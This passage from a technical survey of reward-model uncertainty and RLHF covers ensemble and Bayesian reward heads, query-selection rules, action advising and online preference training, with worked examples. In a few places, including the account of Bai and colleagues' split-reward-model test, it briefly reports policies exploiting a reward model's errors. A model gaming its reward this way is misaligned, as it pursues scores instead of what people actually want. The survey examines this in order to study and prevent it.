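where $\gamma$ is a small positive number. The first head's rewards add up to 5, which costs $25\gamma$, and the second head's add up to −7, which costs $49\gamma$. The first head can remove its cost by subtracting 2.5 from both rewards, and the second by adding 3.5. Both then score the responses 0.5 and −0.5, and the false disagreement disappears. The gap is still 1, so the fit to the comparison has not changed.

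The term uses the sum because penalising each reward separately would also shrink the gap between them. Keeping $\gamma$ small also helps, because centring one pair can conflict with centring another. If three responses should get rewards of 2, 1 and 0, centring the top pair would put the middle response at −0.5, and centring the bottom pair would put it at 0.5. With a small $\gamma$, the head keeps the gaps almost intact and gives rewards near 1, 0 and −1.

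*RewardUQ* calls this step crucial and often overlooked, but the best settings it found for ensembles of small heads had $\gamma=0$ on three of the ten base models. This may be because the comparison loss pushes the two rewards equally in opposite directions, so a head's zero point may stay near where it started.

### Four ways to build the reward model

RewardUQ (ETH Zurich, February 2026) is the most direct comparison of methods so far. Each of the four designs it compares outputs a reward $r$ and an uncertainty $u$, which give an interval from $r-cu$ to $r+cu$ for a chosen multiplier $c$.

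| Design | What training changes | Where the spread comes from |
|---|---|---|
| MLP-head ensemble | 20 small networks on a frozen backbone | Differences between heads |
| LoRA ensemble | 8 low-rank corrections to the backbone, each with a linear head | Differences between corrections |
| Dropout with DPO | The language model itself | 20 random masks before the final layer |
| Bayesian linear head | One list of weights on a frozen backbone | A Gaussian posterior over those weights |

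Each head is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network of fully connected layers, with two layers of 128 units. A penalty can keep each head near its own random starting weights to preserve diversity. This ensemble needs little compute because the heads share a backbone. The LoRA ensemble needs more because each member changes the backbone, but its members can learn different embeddings.

The third design has no separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons directly, and the change in its probabilities implies a reward:

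$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, and $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared. With $\beta=0.1$, if training makes one response 20 times as likely and another half as likely, the first has a reward 0.37 higher. The uncertainty is the standard deviation of this reward across dropout masks, so the earlier objection to a fixed dropout rate also applies.

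The Bayesian linear head uses the Laplace approximation, which is manageable here because the head has only a few thousand weights at most. Its uncertainty is

$$u(x,y)=\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1}z},\qquad H=\lambda I+\sum_i (z_i^+-z_i^-)(z_i^+-z_i^-)^\top ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the prior precision and the sum runs over the comparisons. Each comparison adds evidence only along the direction in which its two embeddings differ.

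Suppose an embedding has two numbers, one for detail and one for formality, and people have compared 100 pairs that differ by 1 in detail and not at all in formality. With $\lambda=1$, $H$ has 101 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The standard deviation of the reward gap is $\sqrt{1/101}\approx0.10$ for a new pair that differs by 1 only in detail, and 1.00 for a new pair that differs by 1 only in formality. We want the uncertainty to be higher for formality because none of the comparisons tested it.

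The formula can give a much larger uncertainty for a single response than for a comparison. Suppose two responses have embeddings $(1,2)$ and $(0,2)$. They are equally formal, so the uncertainty about which is better is only 0.10, but each has $u\approx2.0$ because of the formality they share. No comparison between equally formal responses can reduce that figure. This is the zero-point problem again, and centring the predicted rewards does not help, because it does not change $H$. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) avoids the problem by applying the formula to the difference between the embeddings. That works for choosing questions, but policy training usually needs an uncertainty for each response.

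A full Laplace approximation would also multiply each term in $H$ by $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted preference. RewardUQ omits these weights because they change whenever $\theta$ does, which would require recalculating the whole sum. Without them, each new comparison adds one term, which suits incremental feedback. But $p(1-p)$ is never more than 0.25, so omitting it gives every comparison at least four times the weight it has in the full formula. Without the weights, $H$ also depends only on which responses people compared, not on which ones they preferred. The values of $u$ are therefore more useful for ranking responses than as literal standard deviations.

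### Scoring the intervals

RewardUQ calls a prediction confident when the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons on which the model is confident and right, and the confident-false rate is the share on which it is confident and wrong. Its ranking score combines the two with the overall accuracy $a$:

$$\frac{\text{confident-true rate}}{a+0.2\,(1-a)}-\frac{\text{confident-false rate}}{(1-a)+0.2\,a}.$$

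Four hypothetical models show what the score favours.

| Model | Accuracy | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 80% | 40% | 2% | 0.42 |
| Bold | 80% | 60% | 10% | 0.44 |
| Always confident | 80% | 80% | 20% | 0.40 |
| Always confident, more accurate | 90% | 90% | 10% | 0.62 |

The bold model ranks slightly above the cautious one, despite making five times as many confident mistakes. A model with no uncertainty estimate ranks just below both, or above both if it is more accurate. A high score is therefore only partial evidence of good uncertainty estimates.

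The researchers guarded against this by first looking for well-calibrated settings. They required an ECE of at most 0.05 and tested the upper and lower limits on each preference probability. The second test penalises a limit only when the observed frequency falls beyond it, so very wide intervals pass easily.

### What the comparison found

The team chose its settings on UltraFeedback, which has about 62,000 training comparisons labelled by AI. It also trained each design on Skywork (about 77,000 comparisons) and Tulu 3 (about 273,000). The final test was RewardBench, which covers ordinary chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. The base models were Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and versions of Qwen3 up to 8 billion that the Skywork team had already tuned as reward models. The LoRA and dropout designs used base models of at most 4 billion parameters because of the compute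 they required.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but the MLP-head ensemble beat it after training on UltraFeedback. The starting model mattered more than the choice between these two designs. Both use a frozen backbone, and both did much better when it came from a model already tuned for rewards. On the general-purpose Qwen3 models, they did worse than the LoRA and dropout designs, which can adapt the backbone to the task.

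We should expect this if a general-purpose embedding does not represent everything people care about. *reward-lens* provides a related clue from an older Skywork model, where the difference between two responses reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the layers. Much of the judgement seems to form near the output, and a frozen general-purpose model has not been trained to form it there.

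The tuned models' advantage also reflects their training on about 26 million preference pairs, over 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains. The ranking score depends heavily on accuracy, so the result is stronger evidence that a tuned backbone improves the reward model than that it makes the uncertainty estimates more reliable. RewardUQ does report that tuned backbones gave a better balance between confident correct predictions and confident errors. However, the Bayesian head's posterior treats the backbone as fixed, so it leaves out uncertainty about what the backbone learned from those 26 million pairs.

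Increasing model size gave diminishing returns. Accuracy generally rose or levelled off, but confident errors fell more slowly than confident correct predictions rose. Calibration differed little between designs, and the expected calibration error (ECE) typically stayed below 0.10. One exception was the MLP-head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3, whose error rose sharply, possibly from overfitting.

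The Bayesian head's lead is consistent with a smaller, earlier result. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) applied the Laplace approximation to the last 512 or so weights of a reward model built on a 70-million-parameter language model. After 1,400 comparisons, judged by another reward model instead of people, the Bayesian model's average accuracy over three runs was up to 59.7%, against 56.1% for the standard method. It is unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed, because choosing the second response in each pair purely for its uncertainty gave 59.6%, and choosing it purely for its predicted quality gave 59.3%.

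### Designs and tests that the comparison leaves out

RewardUQ covers the most common designs, but there are others. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2024) applies the Laplace approximation to LoRA weights, so the posterior can cover changes inside the backbone as well as the head. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains a head to predict quantiles and uses the width of an interval between them as the uncertainty. This interval can also be wide because raters disagree, so it doesn't measure epistemic uncertainty alone. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) includes an option that prompts a language model for a range of plausible rewards instead of using an ensemble.

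The largest gap in RewardUQ is that it trained no policy. It left this step out to judge the estimates without the complications of reinforcement learning, so its results do not cover the harder test, in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), whose team overlaps with RewardUQ's, used an MLP-head ensemble in *ActiveUltraFeedback* to choose which responses an AI judge should compare, then trained new models on the judge's answers. Choosing the most uncertain pairs raised a reward model's benchmark score by 0.297, compared with 0.278 for random pairs, a difference just below the 0.02 that the researchers treat as significant. Language models fine-tuned directly on the same comparisons improved by an average of 0.016 with the most uncertain pairs and 0.046 with random ones.

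## Which questions should the agent ask, and when should it ask for help?

An answer can give a reward model a lot of information without changing what the agent should do. This may be why Melikidze and colleagues got worse language models when they selected the most uncertain comparisons than when they selected comparisons at random. Query selection rules differ in whether they account for this.

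### The main rules, with an example

Suppose an ensemble has $M$ equally plausible members, and member $m$ gives a probability $p_m$ that a person will prefer the first of two responses. The simplest rule picks the pair with the largest ensemble variance,

$$\frac1M\sum_m (p_m-\bar p)^2 ,$$

where $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Another common rule picks the pair with the largest mutual information, $H(\bar p)-\frac1M\sum_m H(p_m)$, which is the epistemic term of the entropy decomposition.

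Both formulas depend only on the predicted preferences. Double Thompson sampling also takes into account how good the responses are. It draws a random member $z$ and takes the response that this member scores highest, then draws further members $z'$ until one of them ranks a different response highest:

$$y=\arg\max_n r(x,y_n\mid z),\qquad y'=\arg\max_n r(x,y_n\mid z').$$

The person therefore compares two responses that each have some chance of being the best.

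The expected value of information measures how much better the agent's choice will be, on average, once it has the answer $a$:

$$\mathrm{VOI}=\mathbb E_a\Big[\max_n \mathbb E[r(x,y_n)\mid a]\Big]-\max_n\mathbb E[r(x,y_n)] .$$

For example, suppose two members give these rewards to four responses to one prompt:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Member 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

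The agent can ask a person to compare A with B or C with D. Both ensemble members score A and B equally, so each gives A a 50% chance of being preferred. For C and D, one member gives C an 88% chance and the other gives it 12%.

Before the agent asks, every response has an expected reward of 3. If the person prefers C, the probability that member 1 is right rises from 50% to 88%, and the expected reward of C rises to $0.88\times4+0.12\times2=3.76$. If the person prefers D, the expected reward of D rises to the same value. The answer therefore raises the expected reward by 0.76 each time the agent uses it. The last column of the next table shows what each rule would pick if both members lowered their rewards for C and D by 3.

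| Rule | A and B | C and D | Choice | Choice if C and D are poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the average | 1 bit | 1 bit | Tie | Tie |
| Ensemble variance | 0 | 0.145 | C and D | C and D |
| Mutual information | 0 | 0.47 bits | C and D | C and D |
| Double Thompson sampling (chance of selection) | 0% | 100% | C and D | A and B |
| Expected value of information | 0 | 0.76 | C and D | Neither |

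Lowering both rewards leaves the gap between C and D unchanged, so variance and mutual information still select that pair, even though the agent should now give neither response. Double Thompson sampling switches to A and B, a comparison expected to provide no information. Only the value of information shows that no question is worth asking. Christiano and colleagues called it the ideal rule for this kind of system, but it is hard to calculate for problems much larger than this example.

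### When each answer has a price

In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), which first appeared at a workshop in 2016, Krueger, Evans and colleagues studied an agent that earns a reward for every action but sees the reward only if it pays a cost $c$. Over $n$ steps, it tries to minimise

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^n(\mu^*-R_t+cQ_t)\Big],$$

where $\mu^*$ is the average reward of the best action, $R_t$ is the reward the agent earned, and $Q_t$ is 1 if it paid to see that reward and 0 otherwise.

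If the agent faces the same set of options at every step, the best plan is to ask for a while and then stop for good. If it doesn't ask at one step, it knows no more at the next and has less time left to use an answer, so asking can't become more worthwhile. Thompson sampling alone can't determine when to stop because it includes no way to compare the benefit of an answer with the burden of asking.

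Valuing one answer at a time doesn't work either, because a single answer rarely changes which option looks best. Suppose the agent knows that one option succeeds 60% of the time. A new option has succeeded once in two tries, so with a uniform prior its estimated success rate is 50%. One more success would raise the estimate to 60%, which only equals the known option, so a single question seems worthless. Two successes in a row, which have a 30% chance, would raise it to 67%. Asking twice therefore adds an expected $0.3\times0.067=0.02$ successes per later choice, or 20 over 1,000 choices.

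Krueger and colleagues' rule estimates how many answers in a row it would take for the second-best option to catch up with the best, $\hat m$. The agent keeps asking while

$$c\,\hat m<\alpha\,\widehat{\text{Regret}},$$

where $\widehat{\text{Regret}}$ is the expected loss from committing to the current best option now, and $\alpha$ sets how readily the agent asks. In simulations, the rule never quite beat the other algorithms, but it was more reliable across different prices.

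When actions also lead to new situations, some rewards are never worth observing. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing that position's reward can't improve any move. In one test, the agent had to walk along a corridor before choosing between two branches. Algorithms that estimated the value of each answer did best because they didn't ask about the corridor. On a simple chain of states with a reward at the end, the same algorithms asked too often and did worse overall than others. In *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Schulze and Evans (2018) connected the problem to a type of planning that treats the agent's knowledge as part of its situation, so the agent can plan several answers ahead.

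### Tenfold savings with a fixed language model

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that choosing questions carefully helps with language models. The researchers left Google's Gemini Nano model unchanged and trained an ensemble of ten small reward heads on its embeddings, with a penalty to keep the heads diverse. Gemini Nano wrote 100 responses to each prompt, and the agent selected two for comparison. The heads were trained after every 32 comparisons. In the final test, the agent gave whichever of 100 new responses had the highest predicted reward.

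The usual approach is to ask for a comparison of two randomly drawn responses. Double Thompson sampling matched the performance that random pairs reached after 30,000 comparisons with about a tenth as many. It also needed far fewer comparisons than the best rule that ignored uncertainty, which favoured responses with high predicted rewards. Choosing the pair with the largest variance worked very well at first but later fell far behind double Thompson sampling. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that the variance rule kept selecting pairs that gave more information about responses that earlier feedback had shown to be poor.

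One test prompt, which the agents never asked about, shows how uncertainty estimates can help an agent recover from a mistake. The correct probability that a rater would prefer one response to the other was 57.5%, but the agent using double Thompson sampling sometimes put it below 50%. Its uncertainty interval still extended above 50%, so it remained unsure which response was better, and after more feedback on other prompts it ranked the two correctly. The agent that ignored uncertainty settled on the wrong response.

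These savings may be smaller with human raters, because the answers came from a reward model based on the larger Gemini Pro. This simulated rater was noisy, with only about a 62% chance of giving the same answer twice, but its choices followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly. The language model also never learned from the feedback. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) notes two obstacles to using Thompson sampling when the language model does learn from feedback. Sampling from an exact posterior is infeasible for reward models of this size, and a posterior over rewards is hard to turn into a model that writes text.

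### Choosing questions about current behaviour

As Hu and colleagues found, the most uncertain comparisons are often about behaviour that the agent has abandoned. Feng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DUO*, therefore choose comparisons that are diverse, uncertain and on-policy, meaning typical of the current policy. Their method has three steps:

1. Score each stored attempt $\tau$ by the log probability that the current policy would take the same actions, $O(\tau)=\sum_t\log\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$. Ignore attempts with below-average scores, and sample the others in proportion to how far they are above average.
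2. Cut the sampled attempts into clips and pair them at random. Discard every pair on which all three reward networks favour the same clip, and rank the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted preference.
3. Group the top pairs by their predicted differences in reward at each moment, and ask about one pair from each group.

The second step can discard a pair on which the networks disagree widely. If they give probabilities of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95, the gap between the highest and lowest is 0.40, but all three are above 0.5, so the pair is discarded. A pair with 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 has a gap of 0.20 but stays in the pool because the probabilities fall on both sides of 0.5. This makes sense if the aim is to learn which clip is better rather than by how much.

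Feng and colleagues added these steps to PEBBLE and tested the result on seven simulated robot tasks with a scripted teacher. DUO did at least as well as five other methods on every task except one, where Hu and colleagues' method, which also favours recent behaviour, did slightly better. On a door-opening task, DUO used about 2,760 comparisons, while the others needed nearly their whole budget of at least 4,000 to reach similar performance. Removing any of the three steps worsened the results.

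In a small test with a real person, DUO and PEBBLE each asked 150 questions to teach a simulated four-legged robot to stand up and wave a hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE could hardly stand. The difference is large, but the test had only one teacher, who already knew the task.

### Updating the reward model after every answer

An agent needs an up-to-date estimate of its uncertainty to choose each question in light of the last answer. Most methods get this estimate by retraining on all the answers so far. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) introduces PreferenceEKF, which updates the estimate using only the latest answer. It adapts the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity, such as a vehicle's position, from noisy measurements.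 Here, the hidden quantity is the reward model's weights, and each answer is a measurement.

The filter needs a covariance matrix, which describes how uncertain the weights are and how they vary together. A network with 5,000 weights would need 25 million entries. Zhou and Biyik reduce this to 40,000 by allowing the weights $\theta$ to vary in only 200 directions:

$$\theta=\theta_*+Az ,$$

where $z$ is a list of 200 numbers. The starting point $\theta_*$ and the directions $A$ come from a short training run on eight comparisons. The filter then tracks a Gaussian over $z$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. If the model predicts a preference probability $\hat y$ and the person's answer is $y$, the update is

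$$K=\Sigma H^\top(H\Sigma H^\top+V)^{-1},\qquad \mu\leftarrow\mu+K(y-\hat y),\qquad \Sigma\leftarrow\Sigma-KH\Sigma .$$

$H$ measures how strongly the prediction depends on $z$, and $V$ allows for mistaken answers. Suppose $z$ is a single number with variance 0.07, $V=0.07$ and $H=1$, so $K=0.5$. If the prediction was 50% and the answer is yes, the mean of $z$ rises by 0.25 and its variance halves to 0.035.

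Zhou and Biyik tested PreferenceEKF on 12 simulated tasks, using noisy scripted answers to 60 further comparisons per task. It predicted new answers at least as well as four other methods, including ensembles and dropout. It took about 12 minutes, while an ensemble took roughly five times as long and a Laplace approximation nearly six hours. However, policies trained in simulation on the different methods' reward models performed about equally well. Zhou and Biyik also report good results on recordings of real robot arms, where the only feedback was whether each attempt had succeeded.

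Choosing questions by mutual information raised PreferenceEKF's average score over the run by only 0.01 compared with random questions, which was not statistically significant ($p=0.077$). The ensemble gained 0.12 from choosing its questions, but still scored about 0.04 below PreferenceEKF with random ones. In this experiment, learning more from each answer mattered more than asking better questions. When Zhou and Biyik used crowdsourced answers from real people, none of the methods predicted them well, and none did better by choosing its questions. They think this is probably because the raters had different preferences, which a single Gaussian represents poorly.

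### When random questions do as well

In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested active selection on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. They used an online form of DPO, in which the current policy writes new responses at every step and an AI judge compares them. The active method chose the prompts on which the policy's responses had the highest entropy, and then the pairs of responses with the largest gap in implied reward. It gave no consistent advantage over random choice, and each cycle took about 20 times as long.

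Oh and colleagues suggest that responses from the current policy are already informative, so choosing among them adds little. This could explain much of the difference from the tenfold savings with Gemini Nano. In that experiment, the agent's final answer was the best of 100 responses, but a random pair had only a 2% chance of including the best one. An agent could therefore save many comparisons just by asking about better responses. Uncertainty estimates still seem to have helped, because double Thompson sampling also beat the rule that used predicted rewards alone.

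The negative result is also narrow, because the active method did not measure epistemic uncertainty. A policy's entropy can be high because there are many good ways to answer, and a large gap in implied reward means the model already expects a particular result. Gleave and Irving's earlier failure to beat random choice is more direct evidence because they used ensemble disagreement, but their estimates were only weakly related to the model's errors.

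Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, investigated why active selection had given mixed results in Christiano and colleagues' experiments. Whether it helped depended on how many comparisons the reward model needs and how often the agent produces especially informative behaviour. If a few random comparisons are enough, choosing them more carefully can't reduce the number much. Active selection also helps less when informative behaviour is common. Suppose an agent can ask 100 questions from a pool of 10,000. If 80% of the pool is informative, random choice finds about 80 informative questions and a perfect selection rule finds 100. If only 1% is informative, random choice finds about one, while a perfect rule still finds 100.

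Active selection does help in some settings. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) reports consistent improvements over existing methods on real preference datasets, in reward-model accuracy and in choosing the best of several responses. Even in Oh and colleagues' experiments, active selection sometimes prevented a large drop in general benchmark scores. When they trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model to be harmless, random selection lowered its average score by 9.6 points with one judge, though results varied widely between runs. Active selection barely changed the score.

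For language models trained on their own current responses, choosing comparisons at random seems a reasonable default. Uncertainty estimates help more when useful comparisons are rare and the estimates can find them. Kaufmann and colleagues add practical considerations, such as how easy a question is to answer and how long a person has to wait for it. A complicated rule for choosing questions can make them harder to answer and slower to arrive, even if they are more informative.

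### Disagreement as a reason to explore

Query selection can only choose among behaviours that the agent has already produced. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, instead use disagreement between reward models to encourage new behaviour. Their method, RUNE, trains the policy on

$$r_{\text{total}}=\bar r(s,a)+\beta_t\,\sigma_r(s,a),\qquad \beta_t=\beta_0(1-\rho)^t ,$$

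where $\bar r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of three reward networks' predictions. The agent gets a bonus for going where the networks disagree, and clips of what it does there can become questions for the teacher.

Each network's output lies between −1 and 1, and $\beta_0$ is 0.05, so the bonus never exceeds about 0.06. It matters mainly when two actions have similar predicted rewards. For example, an action with a predicted reward of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.6 gets a total of 0.51, so it ranks above an action with a predicted reward of 0.50 and a standard deviation of zero. The bonus shrinks during training.

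Liang and colleagues added RUNE to PEBBLE and tested it on simulated robot-arm tasks with a scripted teacher. The table shows average success rates over five runs.

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with RUNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close a door | 500 | 80% | 100% |
| Close a window | 500 | 86% | 99% |
| Unlock a door | 2,500 | 64% | 80% |
| Sweep an object into a hole | 5,000 | 80% | 90% |
| Open a door | 4,000 | 100% | 100% |

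Results for some tasks varied widely between runs, so the exact gains are uncertain. RUNE also learned faster than agents given bonuses for visiting unfamiliar states, which suggests that exploring where the reward is uncertain helps more than exploring wherever is new. *UBP2* extends this approach with an agent that plans ahead using uncertainty about the reward, how the environment works, and long-term value. On most tasks, it succeeded earlier than agents without an uncertainty bonus.

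Adding a bonus for uncertainty is the opposite of pessimism. The bonus makes sense while a person is available to judge the results and mistakes do little harm. Without new feedback, it would push the agent towards rewards that nobody has checked.

### Asking for advice while acting

In action advising, a learning agent can ask a more capable teacher which action to take. The agent usually asks whenever an uncertainty estimate exceeds a threshold, until a fixed budget of advice runs out. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (2024) uses a similar threshold to decide when to request a comparison.

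The threshold should reflect the cost of interrupting someone, but uncertainty alone doesn't show how much an answer would help. Suppose two members of an ensemble estimate the long-term value of going left or right:

| Situation | Member 1 (left, right) | Member 2 (left, right) | Variance for going left | Gain from perfect advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open field | 10, 9 | 2, 1 | 16 | 0 |
| Junction | 5, 4 | 4, 5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

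In the open field, the two members give very different values for going left, but both rate left as the better action. At the junction, the uncertainty is much smaller, but the right action depends on which member is correct. A threshold of 1 on the variance would make the agent ask for help in the field but not at the junction. If each interruption carries a penalty of 0.3, the agent should instead ask at the junction and not in the field.

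Krueger and colleagues point out that keeping a person on call is itself costly, and suggest letting the cost of a question depend on the situation. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) divides the questions among many people and allows for trainers who are unreliable or even hostile. Its agent learns from an ordinary reward and asks people about only the most uncertain actions.

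Nuttall (2022), in *Uncertainty Methods in Active Reinforcement Learning*, compared three ways to decide when to ask: a bootstrapped ensemble, Monte Carlo dropout and a variance network, which outputs a mean and a variance. The agents learned four simple control tasks with a budget of 2,000 pieces of advice, which came from trained agents rather than people.

The variance network learned significantly better than the others at balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link arm. It did about as well as the ensemble at driving a car up a hill and landing a spacecraft. This is somewhat surprising because a variance network estimates aleatoric uncertainty, which advice does not remove. One possible explanation is that its training targets include the agent's own changing value estimates, so its variance may also be high where the agent is still learning. On the two-link arm, every method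 used up its advice budget within 150 episodes, so the variance network saved no advice, and any advantage came from when the agent asked rather than how often.

Thresholds were hard to transfer between tasks and methods. Nuttall used 0.3 for the pole and 16 for the car, and the three methods' estimates differed greatly in size even on the same task. To avoid tuning a threshold by hand, Nuttall tried raising it automatically as the agent's reward improved, which cut requests by 33% for the dropout agent on the pole task. None of the methods gave well-calibrated uncertainty estimates for action values, and most of the estimates were too low. An engineer who treated them as standard deviations would therefore set the threshold too high, and the agent would sometimes fail to ask when it needed help.

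## Can a language model be updated continuously as feedback arrives?

In the Gemini Nano experiment, only the reward heads learned from feedback, and the language model kept producing the same kinds of responses. If feedback also changes the language model, engineers have to decide how often to update it, because each update changes the responses that people judge next.

### Three schedules

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, a Google DeepMind paper from March 2026, compare three schedules.

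| Schedule | Who writes the responses that raters compare | What happens after the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Engineers fit one reward model, then train the policy against it |
| Periodic | The policy from the latest round | Engineers fit a new reward model to all the comparisons so far and train a new policy from the starting model |
| Online | The current policy | Each small batch of comparisons slightly adjusts the existing reward model and policy |

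Retraining more often gives fresher responses but costs more. In the paper's periodic version, a round lasts 400 batches of 64 comparisons. A run of 3,200 batches therefore takes eight rounds, and each round processes all the data collected so far:

$$400\times(1+2+\dots+8)=14{,}400\ \text{batches}.$$

That is 4.5 times as much as processing each batch once. Retraining from the start after every batch would take 1,600 times as much. Online training avoids this retraining because it continues from the existing weights.

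### Weekly rounds at Anthropic

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early and influential example of periodic training. Paid workers chatted with Anthropic's models and chose between two responses at each turn. Roughly once a week, the team trained new reward models and policies on the old and new comparisons together, then gave the new policies to the workers. Bai and colleagues called this "online" training, but they trained new models in each round instead of continuing to train the old ones.

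Bai and colleagues wanted fresh data because their reward models were least reliable at high scores. To test this, they split a dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of them. The two reward models gave similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that reward model's errors. They attributed the unreliability to a shortage of comparisons between very good responses. A newly trained policy could supply such responses for comparison.

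In a controlled experiment that supported the idea, two policies each learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses. The first policy's comparisons involved responses from early models. For the second policy, a third of the comparisons involved responses that an early reward model had picked as the best of several, and another third involved responses from the weekly policies. Workers clearly preferred the second policy, so better data helped even though the amount was the same. The experiment does not isolate the effect of updating the policy, because the picked responses may also have contributed.

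The final reward model predicted 74% of choices correctly on the early data but only 67% on data from the later, weekly policies, because good responses are harder to tell apart. Reinforcement learning also tends to make a policy's responses less varied, which leaves less to compare. Bai and colleagues partly offset this by giving workers several versions of the policy at once.

### Online preference optimisation

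Meta also trained its Llama 2 model in rounds. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) points out that neither company had fully released its data, models and training details, and describes a procedure that others could reproduce. The procedure includes an iterative form of DPO, which trains the language model directly on comparisons of its own recent responses.

Singhal, Huang and Fayek recount in *AERO* (2026) that many methods refreshed their data only a few times, while later ones collected a new comparison for every training step. Other researchers changed the training objective to encourage exploration. For example, *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds a bonus for pairs of responses whose difference in reward is still uncertain after earlier comparisons.

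DPO is simple because it needs no separate reward model, but each comparison trains the policy only on the two responses compared. A reward model can score any number of responses that nobody has judged. Asghari and colleagues tried updating the policy without a reward model, and the best version they found did somewhat better than offline training but was not competitive with their online method. Their system therefore uses a separate reward model and updates it along with the policy. The usual online procedure in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses a reward model, but refits it to the whole growing dataset in every round.

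Companies still gather human preferences in rounds. According to the online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, doing this well costs hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data. Training on answers that a program can check avoids much of this expense, but RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* notes that preferences remain the fallback when there is no right answer, as with the tone of an explanation.

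### Updating after every 64 choices

Asghari and colleagues started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had already learned from example responses. Their online system repeats these steps:

1. The current policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts.
2. The system selects two responses to each prompt, and a rater chooses between them.
3. The 64 choices adjust the reward model.
4. The policy trains on two pairs per prompt: the pair that the rater judged, and the pair with the highest and lowest predicted rewards.
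5. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts and trains on pairs selected by their predicted rewards.

The policy therefore trains on many pairs that no rater has seen. It considers each pair in both orders. For a response $Y$ compared with $Y'$, the update is

$$\Delta\theta=\big(p-\tfrac12+\epsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid X)-\beta\,\nabla_\theta D .$$

Here $X$ is the prompt, $p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the rater prefers $Y$, and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. Without $\epsilon$, a prediction of $p=0.7$ gives a signal of +0.2 for $Y$ and −0.2 for $Y'$. The signal lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so one extreme reward cannot dominate an update.

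The last term limits how quickly the policy changes. $D$ measures how far the policy's probabilities for the words in the response have moved from those of an anchor, a second set of weights that follows the policy slowly:

$$\bar\theta\leftarrow\eta\,\bar\theta+(1-\eta)\,\theta .$$

With $\eta=0.99$, for instance, the influence of old weights on the anchor would halve about every 69 updates.

An ordinary KL penalty limits how far the policy can move from a fixed reference, whereas a moving reference mainly limits how fast the policy can move. In the first section's example of two responses with a reward gap of 1, the optimal policy under a penalty with $\beta=1$ chooses the better response 73% of the time. If the reference is then moved to each new optimum, this rises to 88% and then 95%. The policy can therefore keep improving as feedback accumulates, but it has less protection if the reward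 model stays wrong for a long time.

### Why online training collapses

Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online algorithms improve for a while and then deteriorate sharply. Going back to a version from before the collapse, or delaying the collapse with a lower learning rate, gave worse results than adding $\epsilon$ to each signal, which they call an "affirmative nudge". If $\epsilon$ were 0.05, signals of +0.2 and −0.2 would become +0.25 and −0.15.

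The paper shows that the nudge works but does not explain why. Research on similar algorithms suggests a reason. If $s$ is the original signal, the average update splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[(s+\epsilon)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid X)\big]=\mathbb E\big[s\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid X)\big]+\epsilon\,\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(Y\mid X)\big].$$

The second part is the update that would train the policy to imitate the responses it has just produced. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) notes that, by the same identity that justified COACH, this part averages to zero if the responses are a fair sample from the current policy. If they are not, it pulls the policy towards them. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about AsymRE, a Meta algorithm that adds a similar constant.

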